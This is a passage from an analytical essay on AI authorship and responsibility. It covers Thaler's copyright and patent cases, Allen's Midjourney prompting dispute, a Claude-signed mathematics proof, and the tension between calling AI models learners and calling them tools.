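The experiment is the most direct evidence that describing AI in mental terms changes moral judgments, but the two stories differ in more than their vocabulary. In the tool story the artist plans the picture, and in the agent story the network does. A reader who believes the agent story has a good reason to give the artist less credit, as they would a novelist who had used a ghostwriter. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the software's agent-like behavior from that of the human-sounding language. To isolate the effect of the language,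 researchers would have to keep the division of work the same and change only words such as "decides" and "collaborates".

A later experiment, *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, recruited 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. It compared people who wrote with a standard language model and people whose model had been fine-tuned on their own earlier writing, so it wasn't a replication. Participants generally gave the second group more credit for useful texts, but mostly didn't blame the two groups differently for harmful ones. This also suggests that people look at what the human contributed, as they may be doing in the agent and tool stories.

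### A picture with a machine as its author

The art collective Obvious gained from giving a machine the credit. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, also credited a machine when he applied to the US Copyright Office in May 2019 to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture made by a system he calls the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as author and himself as owner, and wrote that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Office refused to register the picture because no human had created it.

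Thaler lost in the district court and then in the federal appeals court in Washington, where Judge Patricia Millett wrote the opinion, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so Millett looked at what its other provisions imply about authors. She gave seven reasons for concluding that authors have to be human. We can see which of these reasons depend on a view of machine minds by supposing that somebody proved the Creativity Machine had a mind.

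| What the Act takes for granted | Would a mind remove the obstacle? |
|---|---|
| Authors can own property | No, the law decides who can own things |
| Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years | No, a mind is not a lifespan |
| Authors can leave a spouse, children or grandchildren | No |
| Owners sign when they transfer a copyright | Not without the legal capacity to sign |
| Authors have a nationality or a home | No |
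| Joint authors intend to combine their work | Yes, if the mind could form intentions |
| Machines are things that people own, use and repair | No, Congress would have to change the wording |

Of Millett's seven reasons, only the one about joint authors concerns minds. She wrote that "machines lack minds and do not intend anything", but offered no evidence. A claim about every machine needs some, given what researchers have found about planned rhymes. Her conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, though, because she relied on the Act as a whole and the other six reasons would remain without it. She said that none of the seven features is a requirement by itself, since a person without children or a fixed home can still be an author. Married women in the nineteenth century wrote books that qualified for copyright even when the law didn't let them own it.

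She also relied on history. The Copyright Office had required a human author since 1973, and she inferred that Congress accepted this when it passed the Act in 1976. An expert commission concluded in 1978 that a computer is an "inert instrument" that does only what someone directs it to do. This is close to what Lovelace said about the Analytical Engine. It is a poor description of a current language model, but Millett needed it only as evidence of what people understood by "author" at the time.

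Thaler objected that companies can be authors even though they aren't human, since under American law an employer counts as the author of what its employees create at work. Millett replied that under the Act an employer is "considered" the author, which presupposes that a person created the work first. She left the question of future machines to Congress, using the example of Data, the *Star Trek* android whose intelligence is comparable to a human's. She evidently didn't think a court could make Data an author just by finding that he had a mind.

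Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. This argument might have been stronger, since the court noted that a person who uses AI can be the author of the result. But he had repeatedly told the Copyright Office that the picture lacked traditional human authorship, and the judges held that he had raised the new argument too late. His description of the machine as an autonomous creator therefore also kept him from claiming the picture as his own.

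In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Thaler asked the Supreme Court whether a work can be copyrighted without a direct, traditional contribution from a human author. The justices declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in place but doesn't endorse its reasoning. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, says it ends Thaler's case, at least for now.

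Thaler made similar claims about inventions, naming another system, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light in patent applications around the world. South Africa granted a patent in 2021 without examining in depth whether a machine can be an inventor. A US appeals court refused in 2022 because the patent statute requires an inventor to be an "individual", which it took to mean a human being. It expressly declined to consider what it called metaphysical matters. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023 from the wording of the British statute, also without relying on a theory of machine minds.

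### Authorship by prompting

Most people who make pictures with AI want to be the author themselves. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He said he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four candidate pictures each time. After further variations, he accepted one, edited it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Copyright Office offered to register his edits if he gave up any claim to the picture Midjourney had generated, but he refused and sued.

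The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Allen's prompts were ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and that Midjourney's training data and random starting noise determined most of how the picture looked. It compares him to a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. Such a collector, it argues, doesn't become the painter, however hard they worked on the directions. The Office adds that nothing in the record suggests the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th.

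With four pictures per prompt, Allen saw about 2,500 candidates. Choosing one supplies about 11 bits of information, since 2¹¹ is 2,048, and a detailed picture contains far more. The prompts contributed more than the choice did, but a few lines of text still leave nearly everything about the picture undecided. Copyright doesn't depend on a count of bits, and a photographer who picks one frame from a long session also makes a small choice, but the photographer has usually also decided where to stand, what to include and when to press the button.

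Allen compares himself with photographers and, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, calls it a double standard that they get copyright even when chance affects the result. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, the costume and the light. Allen can answer that he too chose a scene, a tone and a style, but the photographer decided how that particular picture would look, while Allen described a kind of picture and waited for the software to produce a good one.

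In *Copyrightability*, a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office had concluded that, with the systems generally available at the time, prompts alone don't give users enough control to be authors. In one example, a user asks for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The user doesn't specify the cat's breed or pose, or ask for the human hand that appears in the image holding the newspaper. Some people had objected that Jackson Pollock couldn't predict exactly where his paint would land either. The Office answered that control matters more than predictability, and that Pollock chose the colors, the layers and where to add paint.

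The report didn't recommend a new law. Under its approach, people can still copyright what they add to an AI picture, their own drawing if it remains visible in the output, and a creative arrangement of generated material. Kent Keirsey, the head of the software company Invoke, made "A Single Piece of American Cheese" by generating a picture, then marking one area after another and having the software fill each with something new, about 35 times. The Office at first refused to register the image, but did so in January 2025 for the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-made parts. The registration doesn't cover the parts themselves, much as the copyright in an anthology covers the editor's choice and order of poems but not the poems.

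Keirsey and Allen both selected from what a machine offered them, but Keirsey combined many selections into one composition, while Allen mostly accepted or rejected whole pictures. This is a reasonable place to draw a line, though newer programs will make it less clear. The U.S. Copyright Office says in its brief that Allen's case doesn't concern models released since early 2025 that let users revise a picture step by step in plain English. A user who directs every detail of a picture that way would have a much stronger claim to authorship than Allen, even if she painted none of it by hand.

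*Allen v. Perlmutter* was still pending on May 28, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and the court had apparently not ruled by early December. Both sides have filed their arguments. The decision will probably be the first court ruling on how much creative direction makes an AI user an author.

### A proof signed by Claude

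On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page mathematics paper signed by its model Claude, as the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe rotates, the line through its poles stays in place. Mathematicians call that line an invariant subspace of the rotation. They had wondered for decades whether every well-behaved linear operation on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude's paper constructs an operation that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

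Many journals would reject that signature, even if the proof were correct. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules journals in many fields have imitated, requires authors to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise it, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. Its guidance, like that of *Nature* and the Committee on Publication Ethics, has barred chatbots from being listed as authors since 2023 because they can't take responsibility for a paper. Researchers who use chatbots must say so in the text. Anthropic published the paper itself, so it didn't have to follow these rules.

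An editor who applies them can accept that Claude had the idea for the proof. The objection is about what happens if someone later finds an error or an earlier paper with the same argument. A proof checker reduces the risk of errors, but it can't check whether the paper leaves out somebody's earlier work, as OpenAI's paper on unit distances did. Someone has to reply to that complaint and publish a correction.

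Being able to answer for the work can't be necessary for authorship, however, because journals also list authors who died before publication, and their co-authors answer for them. An editor could treat a model the same way and ask a named person to vouch for the paper. Unlike leaving the model out, this would avoid suggesting that a human found a proof that Claude found. The drawback is that readers take an author's name as a sign that somebody has agreed to answer for the paper, and nobody knows whether Claude can agree to anything in that sense.

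The simplest solution is to state separately who produced the work and who is responsible for it. A paper can say that Claude found the proof and that certain people checked it and will answer for it. Film credits already list the writer and the producer separately. This also avoids a difficulty in Paul and Stokes's argument that creativity implies praise and praise implies responsibility, because readers can learn where a proof came from without deciding whether Claude deserves praise.

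### A learner in training and a tool at output

AI companies often describe a model as a learner when they defend its training and as a tool when somebody complains about its output. Their critics suspect them of choosing whichever description suits them, but the two descriptions don't in themselves contradict each other. A sheepdog learns its work from a shepherd, who then uses it to move sheep. If the dog kills a neighbor's lambs, the neighbor holds the shepherd responsible, even though the dog is capable of learning.

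"Tool" can mean something with no rights or duties, or something whose results its user controls. A hammer is a tool in both senses, but an image generator can be one in only the first. Under *Thaler*, the Creativity Machine is a tool in the first sense. The government argues that Midjourney was not a tool in the second sense because Allen didn't control what it drew. Both positions can be right, in which case the unedited picture has no author, however long someone spent finding it.

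Problems arise when a company draws conclusions from both descriptions. Suppose it says that a model should be free to learn from songs because a human student is, and that a user who asks for a lyric is responsible for the copy because the model is only the user's tool. A student is free to learn from songs, but she must answer for any lyric she later publishes. A model can't do that, so if it is given the same freedom, someone else must take on the duty. The Munich judges gave good reasons for holding the company responsible rather than the user.

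A company can avoid the problem by defending training as fair use without comparing the model to a student, or by keeping the comparison and accepting responsibility for copied output. It can't reasonably claim that the model is as free as a student to learn from other people's work while holding only the user responsible when the output copies that work.

Anthropic's positions are a harder test. The company let Claude sign a proof, and in *Concord* it argues that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear. A person also asked for the proof, yet Anthropic didn't name that person as the author. If people don't get credit for a proof they asked for, why should they be blamed for a lyric they asked for? Anthropic could reply that credit and liability are different questions, because someone who orders a forged painting may be liable without having painted it. But the forger is liable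 too, and when a model produces the forgery, only the company that trained it could take the forger's share of the liability.

Thaler's position was less consistent than either of these. He described the Creativity Machine as an author and then claimed its copyright as its employer. The Copyright Office's review board replied that he had no contract with the machine. An employee can agree to give up the rights in her work, but Thaler's claim treated the machine as a person when it created the copyright and as a possession, like a camera, when the copyright passed to him without its agreement.
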